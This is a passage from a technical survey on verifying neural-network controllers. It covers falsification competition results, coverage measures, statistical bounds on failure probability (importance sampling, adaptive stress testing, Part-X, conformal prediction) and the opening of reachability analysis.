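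Random sampling also does well on benchmarks other than the magnet. In the fixed format, it found at least one violation for 18 of the 22 requirements on which it has results, and for 15 it succeeded in all ten runs. These high success rates are partly due to the choice of benchmarks, since a requirement that no tool can falsify is of little use for ranking tools. The rates therefore measure how well searches find failures that exist, not how common failures are among neural controllers in general.

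Ten runs are also too few to measure a tool's success rate precisely. A tool that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has a 5.6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. On the wider band in the fixed format, ForeSee's successes fell from eight runs in 2025 to five in 2026, ATheNA's fell from three to one, and ARIsTEO's rose from two to four. Chance alone could explain all of these changes.

The two language-model searchers had very different results on the magnet. LLM-Falsifier, which was not a competition entrant, succeeded in only one of ten runs on the basic requirement, and that run needed 97 of its 100 permitted simulations. The low cap alone does not explain this, because random sampling, which needs 38.6 simulations on average, should succeed within 100 about 93 per cent of the time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method does worse where the signal names give few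 clues about cause and effect. Here, the names "reference" and "position" give little indication of which sequence of jumps will upset the controller. Yet GLLMPro, which also relies on a language model, succeeded in all ten runs in the fixed format and was the only 2026 entrant to do so on the wider band. Its median on the basic requirement was 113 simulations, so a cap of 100 would have stopped about half of its runs before they succeeded.

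The start-up requirement shows that failed searches, even by several tools, can be weak evidence that no violation exists. Four tools found no violation in the free format, although it also allows the stepped signals with which other searches found violations. LLM-Falsifier found a violation in the free format with its first simulation in every run, even when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and their ranges. The tendency to try extreme values, mentioned earlier, would explain this.

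A missing result is also easy to mistake for a failed search. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues noted that nobody had run random sampling in the free format on the wider band, the start-up requirement, the condenser or the F-16. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison lists random sampling with zero successes on all four, which makes the method look worse than the evidence supports.

### Learned controllers against traditional ones

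In 2022 Song and colleagues compared controllers, whereas the competition compares searches on a given controller. They ran 100 random input signals on nine systems, each with its original controller and with networks trained by reinforcement learning. On the requirements they classed as hard safety, the traditional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones in seven systems. The learned controllers did worse on a wind turbine and on automatic parking, where the network had to meet several requirements or issue several commands at once. The learned controllers did better on a water tank and the steam condenser, because the PID controllers briefly overshot their targets.

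In every system, at least one controller passed all 100 random tests. Song and colleagues concluded that random sampling could not properly evaluate hard safety. They then tested the controllers that had passed with two established falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, using two optimisers for each. They judged that these methods, designed with traditional controllers in mind, were not effective enough on learned ones.

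That judgement is hard to establish from failed searches alone. A low success rate could mean that the search is weak or that the controller is safe, and this selection favoured safe controllers, since any that had failed a random test were already out. A failed search counts against the tool only if another method finds a violation of the same requirement, as happened with the competition's condenser. (The learned condenser controller that passed Song and colleagues' random tests was a different network, and its pressure could deviate by 0.5 in either direction. The competition's entire band is only 0.5 wide.)

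### The steam condenser

The competition's condenser benchmark uses the same steam-flow range and pressure band as Yaghoubi and Fainekos's test, and the requirement again applies to the last 5 of 35 seconds. The model, requirement and rules were the same in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 FReaK found a violation in all ten runs, using an average of 45.1 simulations and a median of 29, and the checker confirmed every violation. FReaK did not enter in 2026. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found no violations in either year, though ConBO-LS's 2026 entry repeats its 2025 results.

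FReaK's ten successes all came in the free format. In the fixed format, which uses 20 constant segments, neither year's results contain a violation by any tool, including FReaK. Its successes can therefore be compared only with the free-format row of the table, and even there the tools searched different signals. FReaK and ConBO-LS used smooth curves through evenly spaced points, possibly with different numbers of points. ForeSee used stepped signals. FalCAuN set the flow to 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01 at one-second intervals and joined these values with straight lines.

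ConBO-LS used the same kind of curve as FReaK and still failed, so the search method probably matters as well as the shape of the signal. The steam flow stays within 0.25 per cent of its middle value, and a nonlinear plant may respond almost linearly over so narrow a range. FReaK's surrogate is linear, and its solver finds the exact worst input on that surrogate. ARIsTEO's surrogate is also linear but much simpler, and ARIsTEO searches for the worst input by simulated annealing. ATheNA also failed, even with a hand-written hint that rewarded large swings in the steam flow from second 29.5 onwards.

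Yaghoubi and Fainekos had already published the failure before either competition. They found it using gradient descent, in searches that could adjust the flow at every instant, and even then the pressure left its band by only about 0.002. The failing inputs may make up a very small part of the search space, which would fit Part-X's results. In the free format, Part-X found no violation and estimated the failing share of inputs at zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to zero.

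The loop is unsafe, but in the 2026 results five different tools found no failures in up to 75,000 free-format simulations. That would look like strong evidence of safety to someone who knew only those results.

### What it would cost to test everything

Simulations can prove safety if the tester knows how fast the robustness value can change as the test input changes. Suppose a test input consists of d numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a unit cube. Let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one number. The robustness value has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the value by more than L·r.

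Divide the cube into smaller cubes of side s and simulate the input at the centre of each. Every possible input lies within s/2 of some centre, so its robustness value is at most L·s/2 lower than the value there. If all the centres have robustness values above m, the whole cube is safe as long as L·s/2 is no larger than m. The largest side that works is s = 2m/L, and the number of simulations is

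(1/s)^d = (L/2m)^d

If L is ten times m, this is 5^d. The table assumes that ratio for some of the systems described earlier, so it illustrates only the effect of d.

| Test input | d | Simulations | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 2 | 25 | 25 seconds |
| Magnet, fixed format | 3 | 125 | 2 minutes |
| Cruise control, starting state | 4 | 625 | 10 minutes |
| Transmission, ten control points | 10 | 9.8 million | 113 days |
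| Condenser, fixed format | 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3 million years |
| Five cars, fixed format | 40 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^20 years |

Proving a loop safe also takes more simulations the closer the loop comes to violating its requirement. Halving the margin m multiplies the number of simulations by 2^d, which is about a million for the condenser's 20 numbers.

A tester can save simulations by starting with large cubes and splitting only those not yet shown to be safe. A cube is safe if the value v at its centre exceeds L·s/2, so a large margin lets one simulation clear a large region. The tester can also use a finer grid for the inputs that matter most. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car's starting position varies by 20 metres and the ego car's by only 1, so most of the tests should go to the lead car's position. Even with both measures, the number of simulations still grows exponentially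 with the number of inputs when many inputs matter and the margin is small in much of the input space.

The proof requires knowing L, which simulations alone cannot establish. If two tests differ by 0.1 and their robustness values differ by 3, L is at least 30, but another pair could have a steeper change. Combining inequalities into a formula does not increase L, because if each inequality's value changes by at most L·r, so do the minimums and maximums built from them. A jump in the system's behavior, however, can rule out any finite L. For a requirement about gears, this happens if the car shifts into third at one throttle setting and stays in second at a setting arbitrarily close to it.

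### Why L can grow with the length of the run

An upper bound on L has to come from the equations, and it can grow exponentially with the number of control periods. Suppose that over one period the plant magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor a, and that a difference between two commands moves the next state by at most b times as much. If the network's output changes at most ℓ times as fast as its input, two states a distance r apart are at most (a + bℓ)·r apart one period later. After K periods, the distance is at most

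(a + bℓ)^K · r

For the one-neuron loop introduced earlier, x(k+1) = 1.1 · x(k) − 0.5 · tanh(x(k)) + w(k), this gives a factor of 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 per period. Over 50 periods, it allows a difference in the starting state to grow 16-billion-fold.

The bound is so high because it is calculated as if the controller pushed the two states apart, but the controller pushes them together. The derivative of the whole loop, 1.1 − 0.5 · (1 − tanh²(x)), always lies between 0.6 and 1.1, which lowers the bound to 1.1^50, or about 117. Close to zero the derivative is near 0.6, so differences shrink. If a tester could show that the state never leaves that region, L would not grow with time.

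Otherwise, doubling the run to 100 periods raises the bound from 117 to about 13,800. If three independent starting values all behave this way, doubling the run multiplies the number of simulations needed for the same margin by 117^3, or about 1.6 million. Exhaustive testing of a long run therefore requires a great deal of computation, even when the tester can vary only a few values.

### Measuring how much the tests have covered

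A tester who cannot obtain a proof can still measure how widely the tests are spread. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) discusses several measures of this spread and proposes a new one.

**Dispersion** is the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest test. By the covering argument, if every test has a robustness value above m and L times the dispersion is at most m, the loop is safe for every input in the search space.

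With many inputs, the gaps stay large however the tester places the tests. For the magnet's three numbers, an even grid of 11 × 11 × 11 tests takes 1,331 simulations and brings the dispersion down to 1/22, or about 0.045. For the condenser's 20 numbers, 1,500 tests, or even the 15,000 from all ten runs, can do no better than a single test at the centre of the cube, which has a dispersion of 0.5. The cube has 2^20 corners, about a million, and any two of them differ by the full range in at least one number. A test can therefore be closer than 0.5 to at most one corner, so even 15,000 tests leave nearly all the corners at least that far away. Some steam-flow signal therefore differs from every test by at least half the permitted range in at least one segment.

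**Star discrepancy** measures how evenly the tests are distributed. For every box with one corner at the origin, it compares the share of the tests inside the box with the box's volume, and takes the largest difference:

D* = max over b of | (number of tests in [0,b]) / N − volume of [0,b] |

Here b is the box's far corner. If the lower half of a single input's range contains 70 per cent of the tests, the discrepancy is at least 0.2. But evenly distributed tests can still leave large gaps, because a wide box has little volume when there are many inputs. With 20 inputs, the box in which every input is below 0.79 has a volume of 0.9 per cent. A set of tests with a discrepancy of 1 per cent could leave that box empty, and so include no signal that stays in the lower 79 per cent of the range throughout.

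**Cell coverage** divides the space into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one test. The number of cells can be astronomically large, so Adimoolam and colleagues compare logarithms. If l is the total number of cells and N_c the number that contain a test, their measure, cell occupancy, is

log N_c / log l

Unlike the neuron measure NLC, occupancy never falls when the tester adds a test, but it is easy to misread. Splitting the range of each of the condenser's 20 numbers in half gives 1,048,576 cells. If 1,500 tests all fall into different cells, the occupancy is 53 per cent, although 99.86 per cent of the cells are empty. With ten intervals per number, the same tests score at most 16 per cent. A cell also counts as covered after one test, however much of it remains untested.

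Adimoolam and colleagues prove that covering more cells eventually leads to a counterexample if robustness varies continuously with the input and there is a counterexample whose neighbours also violate the requirement. If all inputs within a distance ε of that counterexample fail, any grid cell of side ε or less that contains it lies entirely inside the failing region, so a search that keeps testing new cells will eventually reach that cell. However, the tester does not know ε before finding the failure. If ε is 0.1 and the input has ten dimensions, the grid needs 10 billion cells, and the search may need to visit nearly all of them. A failing region as thin as the condenser's appears to be would need an even finer grid.

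All these measures can be applied to either the inputs or the plant's states, and the results can differ. A good controller cancels disturbances, so widely spread inputs can produce nearly identical trajectories and leave most of the state space unvisited. Measuring state coverage would reveal this. But a large model may not expose its state, and a search that tries to fill gaps in state coverage may waste time on states the plant cannot reach. Adimoolam and colleagues chose input coverage for these reasons.

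Spreading simulations across the whole space also leaves fewer for finding failures, since most of the space is safe. Adimoolam and colleagues' algorithm therefore samples more often in regions where the robustness values are low, and starts local searches from the points with the lowest values there. On a difficult requirement for Toyota's engine model, it found a violation with every random seed tried, while random sampling and CMA-ES alone found none. Even so, Adimoolam and colleagues write that when testing finds no bugs in a system, "we cannot draw any conclusion about its correctness".

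### When the failure is outside the search space

Even perfect coverage applies only to the signals that the input parameterisation can produce. Consider an invented plant that swings once per second when disturbed:

x'' = (2π)² · (u − x)

The plant starts at rest at x = 0, the input u can take any value from −1 to 1, and x must stay between −5 and 5 for 10 seconds. Suppose the tester uses five constant segments of 2 seconds each. Within each segment, x completes exactly two swings between 0 and 2u and is back at rest at zero when the next segment begins. The plant therefore never moves further than 2 from its starting point, whichever five values the tester picks. Dispersion could fall to zero and cell coverage could reach 100 per cent without a violation.

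If u can change every half second, the plant fails almost at once. An input of 1 takes x to 2, switching to −1 takes it to −4, and switching back takes it to 6 after 1.5 seconds. By the end of the run, the swings reach 40. The five-segment search would have found a wide margin at every point and proved that the requirement holds for every signal it could represent.

The competition's results for random sampling show a milder form of this effect, because the search rule is the same in both formats and only the signals differ. On the magnet's basic requirement, random sampling needed 38.6 simulations in the free format and 277.2 in the fixed one, so violations were about seven times as common among the free signals. The fixed format did better on the transmission's first-gear requirement. Random sampling found a violation in all ten runs with the fixed format's stepped signals, but in only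 one run with the free signals, after 923 simulations. Sudden throttle changes may cause the gear shifts that this requirement forbids, and smoother signals would contain fewer such changes.

In the condenser's fixed format, each segment lasts 1.75 seconds, so the steam flow can change only two or three times during the 5 seconds in which the requirement applies. The published violations all came from more flexible signals. The tools that found no violation in the fixed format may therefore have failed because it contains none.

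## Can simulation put a bound on the probability of failure?

The searches described so far treat every permitted input alike, however rarely it occurs in practice. To put a probability on failure, a tester also needs a distribution p(x) that gives the likelihood of each test input x, such as the winds an aircraft meets or the distances at which other drivers brake. Engineers can write this distribution down from experience or learn it from recorded data. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, in which f(x) is the trajectory that input x produces and ψ is the requirement:

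| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | find x such that f(x) violates ψ |
| Find the most likely failure | maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) violates ψ |
| Estimate the probability of failure | P = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}] |

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs drawn from p. The second and third tasks can have very different answers. Suppose one failing input has a probability of one in 10 million and 100,000 others each have a probability of one in a billion. The total probability of failure is then about one in 10,000, a thousand times the probability of the most likely failure.

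### What a batch of safe simulations is worth

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from p and all n runs are safe. If the probability of failure is P, the chance of this result is (1 − P)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out every P that would make the chance smaller than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − P)^n = 0.05 gives the limit:

P ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

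| Safe runs | Upper limit on P | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 minutes |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 25 minutes |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 4 hours |
| 3 million | one in a million | 35 days |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 95 years |

The formula does not depend on how many numbers make up each input, so a test of the five cars, with 40 numbers per input, needs no more runs than a test with two. The covering argument in the previous section needed about 10^28. But the tester learns only that failures are rare. None of the 15,000 random draws broke the transmission's speed limit, which puts the failing share of inputs below 0.02 per cent, but full throttle still breaks the limit.

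The 95 per cent means that if P were above the limit, the procedure would produce a batch with no failures less than one time in 20. The formula therefore does not apply if a team reruns the batch with new random inputs until one has no failures. A team that repairs the controller after a failure also cannot count the old version's safe runs.

The formula also doesn't apply to runs chosen by an adaptive search, because those inputs do not come from p and each one depends on earlier results. Suppose 1 per cent of all inputs fail. The chance that 1,500 random draws miss them all is about one in 3.5 million. An adaptive search, however, can get stuck among safe inputs for all 1,500 runs, and may do so every time it starts in the same area. When a search is effective, failures are far more common among its runs than in operation. To get a valid limit, a tester can follow the search with a separate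 random batch or correct for the way the inputs were chosen.

### Importance sampling

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because most runs contribute nothing to the estimate except another zero. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. It then weights each failure by how much less likely the input is in reality:

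estimate of P = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · 1{x_i fails}, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a strong gust occurs in one flight in 1,000, and a tester includes a gust in half of all simulations. Each run with a gust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and all 50 had a gust, the estimated probability of failure is 50 · 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Random sampling would need 10,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

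The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every failing input that p can. The best proposal is p restricted to failures, since every weight then equals P and one run gives the exact answer. Constructing it requires knowing P, but a tester can approximate it. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, work backwards from collisions to estimate v(s), the probability of failure from each state s. If a disturbance x leads from s to s′, the ideal proposal is

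q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

For example, suppose a gust has a probability of 1 per cent, and half of all runs fail after a gust but only one in 1,000 fails without one. The ideal proposal then produces the gust 83 per cent of the time. The test case was a car turning left across the path of other drivers, who occasionally sped up, slowed down or changed their minds about turning. The method found more collisions than random sampling in scenes with two cars and with five. Each car has 900 possible states, so a table for two cars has 810,000 entries, but one for five would have about 6 × 10^14. The method therefore solved the problem for pairs of cars and used a trained network to combine the solutions.

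Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, avoid the table altogether. In their method, SPAIS, a neural network looks at the current state and proposes the next disturbance. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π p(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t)

Such products can vary enormously. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of 190 million, while a ratio of 0.9 gives less than a billionth, so a few runs can dominate the estimate if the proposal is poor. SPAIS trains its network on a set of runs that it gradually moves towards the distribution of failures. It counts near misses as partial failures because there would otherwise be almost nothing to train on at the start.

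Delecki and colleagues gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the true probability. The cross-entropy method also learns a proposal, but one that does not depend on the state.

| System | Failures per million runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 19.6 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
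| Car at a crosswalk | 59.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22.3 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 that must avoid the ground | 65.9 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were about half the true value and varied little between repetitions, so agreement between repeated estimates is no evidence that they are right. Occasional samples of the other fall have huge weights and would in principle correct the estimate, but 50,000 runs may contain none. SPAIS found both falls. On the F-16, where each run has 1,200 disturbance values, SPAIS learned to corrupt the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre.

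The "true" probabilities come from 10 million random runs of each system. The pendulum failed in about 196 of its runs, which leaves an uncertainty of around 7 per cent, so the comparison could hardly have shown an error smaller than SPAIS's.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures are of little use to an engineer. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

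maximise Π p(x_t | s_t), provided that the final state is a failure

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives log p(x_t | s_t) as its reward. These rewards add up to the log of the whole sequence's probability, so the most likely sequence earns the highest total. At the end of the run, the agent receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to how far the run was from failure. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely failure earns more than a likely safe run. A failure that needs a single one-in-1,000 gust lowers the total reward by 6.9, and one that needs three separate one-in-100 gusts lowers it by 13.8, so the agent searches for the first kind.

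Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched encounters between two and three aircraft for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The software came as a compiled program whose internal state they could not access. The agent therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and returned to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that had led there. The tree search from the earlier sections selected which sequences of seeds to extend.

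A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for likely failures of one that the other avoids. Lee and colleagues used it to find encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the system it was to replace, and reported their findings to the developers. Neither version estimates P, because the search concentrates on one failure sequence and there may be any number of slightly less likely ones.

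### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a surrogate for all three tasks. A Gaussian process, the model behind Bayesian optimisation, predicts the probability that each input fails. Every round adds three simulations:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs;
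- one drawn from the predicted failing region in proportion to p.

The first two choices also favour likely inputs in early rounds. At the end, the method evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the likelihood of the points where it predicts failure:

estimate of P = Σ p(x_i) · g(x_i) / Σ p(x_i)

Here g is 1 where the surrogate predicts failure and 0 elsewhere.

The main test was a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. A flight simulator generated the images from the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The search simulated 999 images, of which 571 were failures. The estimated probability of failure was 0.58 per cent, so random sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of images. Moss and colleagues wrote that their method was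 supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The true failure probability for the runway network is unknown, but on three test functions where it is known, the estimates were within 1 per cent after 999 evaluations. This accuracy depends on exploring widely enough. In a test with two separate failing regions and only 90 evaluations, the error was 3.6 per cent with all three choices and 94 per cent when the method sampled only near predicted boundaries. A region that the surrogate has missed contributes nothing to the estimate, and nothing in the method's output shows the omission. The method is also limited to few inputs, because its grid has 250,000 points for two inputs and would need 125 million for three at the same spacing.

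### Part-X

Part-X tries to say how large a share of the search space fails, even when it has found no failure. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, divide the space into boxes and proceed as follows:

1. Simulate some inputs in each undecided box and fit a separate Gaussian process to their robustness values.
2. Add simulations where that process makes a low value most promising.
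3. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the box. If the lowest is positive, label the box safe. If the highest is negative, label it failing.
4. Cut each undecided box in two and repeat, until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

Later simulations can change a label. Each box has its own model, so the robustness value can jump from one box to the next, for example where a gear changes. Part-X then reports the falsification volume, the share of the space where the models predict a violation. If all inputs are equally likely, this share is P.

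Part-X's error bounds depend on three assumptions: the robustness value is smooth within pieces of the space, the first samples in a box yield a model that passes a statistical check, and the settings that govern how quickly the value can vary are known. In practice, Part-X estimates these settings from the simulations.

Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times on the F-16, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. The tester could vary three starting angles, and a higher starting altitude made the task easier. Shares are in parts per million:

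| Starting altitude | Runs with a violation | Estimated failing share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 feet | 50 | 687 | 671 to 702 |
| 2,338 feet | 35 | 4.9 | 0 to 12 |
| 2,338.4 feet | 4 | 3.3 | 0 to 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 feet | 0 | 3.1 | 0 to 8.8 |
| 2,350 feet | 0 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.048 |

At 2,300 feet, uniform random sampling gave 679, which agrees well. At 2,350 feet, the number of simulations alone could not support such a low upper limit. If all 250,000 had been random draws without a failure, the limit would be 12 per million, or 250 times higher. The extra confidence comes from the Gaussian processes, so it depends on their assumptions being right.

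The interval at 2,338 feet includes zero, although 35 runs had found a violation. The published figures fit an interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations of the 50 estimates either side of their average. Such an interval measures how close together the estimates are, and the pendulum example showed that estimates can be close together and still wrong.

### Part-X against its own counterexamples

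Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 falsification competition to report probabilities. Khandait and colleagues print its probability intervals next to the number of runs that found a violation, but decline to analyse them in depth. The table shows some results in the fixed input format. The last column is the number of violations divided by the number of simulations, calculated from the competition's random-sampling results and counting each unsuccessful run as 1,500 simulations.

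| Requirement | Part-X runs with a violation | Part-X 95% interval | Failing share from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, last gap at most 40 | 10 | 28.3% to 88.6% | 6.1% |
| Magnet, basic | 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 0.36% |
| Magnet, start-up | 10 | 0 to 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Transmission, second gear | 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Cars, all gaps above 7.5 (CCx) | 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| Cars, lasting gap | 0 | 0 to 0 | no violation in 15,000 runs |

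On CCx, which applies to the first 50 seconds, Part-X found a violation in all ten runs and still reported a 95 per cent interval from zero to zero. The failing share cannot be zero, because random sampling also found violations in six of its ten runs. The counterexamples from Part-X would not be enough to show this, since a single point has no volume. About one random input in 74 fails the second-gear requirement. The interval in the first row is too high, starting at more than four times the share that random sampling suggests. The estimate from ten random-sampling runs is uncertain by about a third, which is too little to explain the gap.

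The number of inputs probably explains part of this. The F-16 has three, while a CCx input consists of 40 numbers. Suppose a Gaussian process can confidently predict a violation only within a tenth of the range on either side of a known counterexample in each dimension. That neighbourhood fills 0.2^40 of the space, or about 10^−28, so no practical number of check points would land in it. Where the model is uncertain, the estimate depends on whether Part-X counts doubtful points as failures, and counting them could also make the estimated share of failures much too high.

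An interval from zero to zero therefore means that the fitted models predicted no measurable failing volume in any run. It does not show that the loop is safe, or even that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. Part-X gave the same interval for the unsafe steam condenser and for the lasting-gap requirement, for which ForeSee found violations in eight of ten runs. For these benchmarks, the 3/n limit from a random batch is weaker but more trustworthy.

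### Statistical reachable sets

A tester may want to know which states the plant can reach as well as how often it fails. The tester can construct a statistical reachable set from simulations alone, but this set contains the next run's states only with a chosen probability, whereas an over-approximation contains every reachable state.

Scenario optimisation draws n random inputs, simulates them and fits the smallest set of a given shape around the results. For the six state variables of the cruise control benchmark, the set could be a box, which has 12 faces and therefore 12 adjustable numbers. Let ε be the tolerated probability that a future run lands outside. For convex problems such as this one, with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the fitted set misses more than a share ε of future runs is at most

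Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n−i)

This is the chance of fewer than d successes in n trials that each succeed with probability ε. If d = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)^n, the formula for a batch of safe runs. A tester who records only the lowest robustness value in 299 runs can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of future runs will go lower. The box around the cruise control states needs about 1,800 runs for the same guarantee. Separate boxes for the 50 control periods together have 600 adjustable numbers and need about 64,000 runs.

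Conformal prediction reduces this cost by giving each run a single score. The tester first fits a surrogate that predicts the trajectory, then simulates n fresh random inputs and records the largest prediction error in each run. Let q be the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

The next run's error is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α, because all n + 1 runs come from the same distribution and the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For example, if the surrogate predicts a smallest margin of 14 metres and the 190th of 199 errors is 3 metres (invented numbers), the margin will be at least 11 metres with probability at least 95 per cent. A band of width q around the whole predicted trajectory is a statistical reachable set. If the band contains no unsafe state, the probability of failure is at most α.

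The guarantee holds for any surrogate, neural network or not, however inaccurate it is. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) points out that a poor surrogate leads to a wider interval. Its method computes such an interval for the robustness value in each region of the input space. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the method labels the region safe or unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region, since a surrogate is usually more accurate in a smaller one. The "safe" label is a guarantee about an input drawn at random from the region, so some inputs in it may still fail.

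Conformal prediction needs only 19 runs for 95 per cent coverage, with q set to the largest of the 19 errors. With fewer runs, the only valid band is infinitely wide. But the 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the tester might have drawn, and 38 per cent of those sets give a band that misses more than one future run in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that a particular band misses no more than that, the tester needs 59 runs, the same number as for bounding the probability of failure at 5 per cent. For a miss rate of one in a million, even the average guarantee requires 999,999 runs.

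### When operation differs from the test distribution

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the distribution that the tester sampled. This assumption matters most when the claimed probability of failure is small. If the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the sampled distribution and the one met in use, a failure probability of P in testing can be as high as P + δ in use. If P is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, the bound rises to about one in 100.

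A tester can do better knowing that no input is more than c times as likely in real use as in the simulations, because the failure probability is then at most c times as high. In the cruise control benchmark, suppose the tester samples the lead car's starting position evenly from 90 to 110 metres, but in real traffic it is spread evenly between 90 and 92. Then c is 10, and an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure probability becomes 2 per cent. If all four starting values are each concentrated in a tenth of their range, c is 10,000 and the bound is useless. If the lead car can start at 85 metres, no c is large enough, because the tester's sampling range excludes that position.

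Estimates of P have the same weakness. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the assumed model of operation, in which approach angles have a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the runway detector failed at every angle above 5 degrees, the probability of failure under this model would be about three in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, it would be 2.3 per cent, more than 700 times as high.

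If the new distribution is known, importance weights can correct for the change, both in estimates of P and in conformal prediction. The tester reuses the old runs and gives more weight to those that resemble the new conditions. In the example with the lead car between 90 and 92 metres, only about 150 of 1,500 runs would count. If the controller is retrained, however, the tester has to simulate a fresh batch, because the new network produces different trajectories even if the inputs keep their distribution.

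### A small probability and a worst case

Whether a small probability of failure is acceptable depends on how often the system runs and who bears the failures. If a million cars each brake hard once a day, a failure probability of one in a million means about one failure a day, and 0.2 per cent means about 2,000. The same people may also bear the failures repeatedly. A landing system that fails only on steep approaches can have a low average failure rate and still fail every day at an airport where all approaches are steep.

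A worst-case guarantee covers every input within the permitted ranges, so it needs no probability distribution over inputs and still holds if traffic changes within those ranges. It does require the ranges, because if a gust can have any strength or an oncoming car can swerve at any moment, some sequence of events will make any controller fail. In that case, it is more useful to estimate how likely such a sequence is.

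For the ACAS Xu encounters in which the aircraft closed vertically, 1.5 million random simulations without a collision would have supported an upper limit of two collisions per million encounters. That limit would have been correct, since the measured rate was about one in 21 million, but it would not have ruled out the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

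## How does reachability analysis prove that a loop is safe?

Like a simulation, reachability analysis repeatedly samples the state, computes a command and moves the plant. But each operation acts on a whole set of states and returns an over-approximation of the result.

### One control period at a time

In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and colleagues set out the computation for a sample-and-hold loop. With a safety check added, it looks like this:

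```
R ← the permitted starting states
repeat for each control period:
    U ← a set containing every command the network gives for states in R
    P ← R combined with U
    tube ← a set containing every state the plant passes through
           during the period, starting from P
    if tube touches the unsafe region: return "unknown"
    R ← a set containing every state at the end of the period
return "verified"
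```

The check uses the whole tube because the plant could enter and leave the unsafe region between two samples. The command stays constant between samples, so the tool can treat it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. If the requirement is to reach a target, the tool must instead show that an entire reachable set lies inside the target.

A small invented loop shows where precision gets lost. The plant's speed equals the command, x' = u, and the control period is one second, so

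x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

A network with two neurons computes the command:

u = −0.5 · relu(x) + 0.5 · relu(−x)

The function relu(y) equals y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. The command is −0.5x in both cases, so the loop halves the state every second. From the starting set [−1, 1], the true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and about [−0.001, 0.001] after ten. A tool can't reduce a real network to a simple formula like this and has to work through the neurons one by one, so it does the same here.

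### Intervals

An interval keeps only the lowest and highest value of a quantity. If x lies in [−1, 1], relu(x) and relu(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. That is exactly the range of commands the network can give. The tool then adds state and command:

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]

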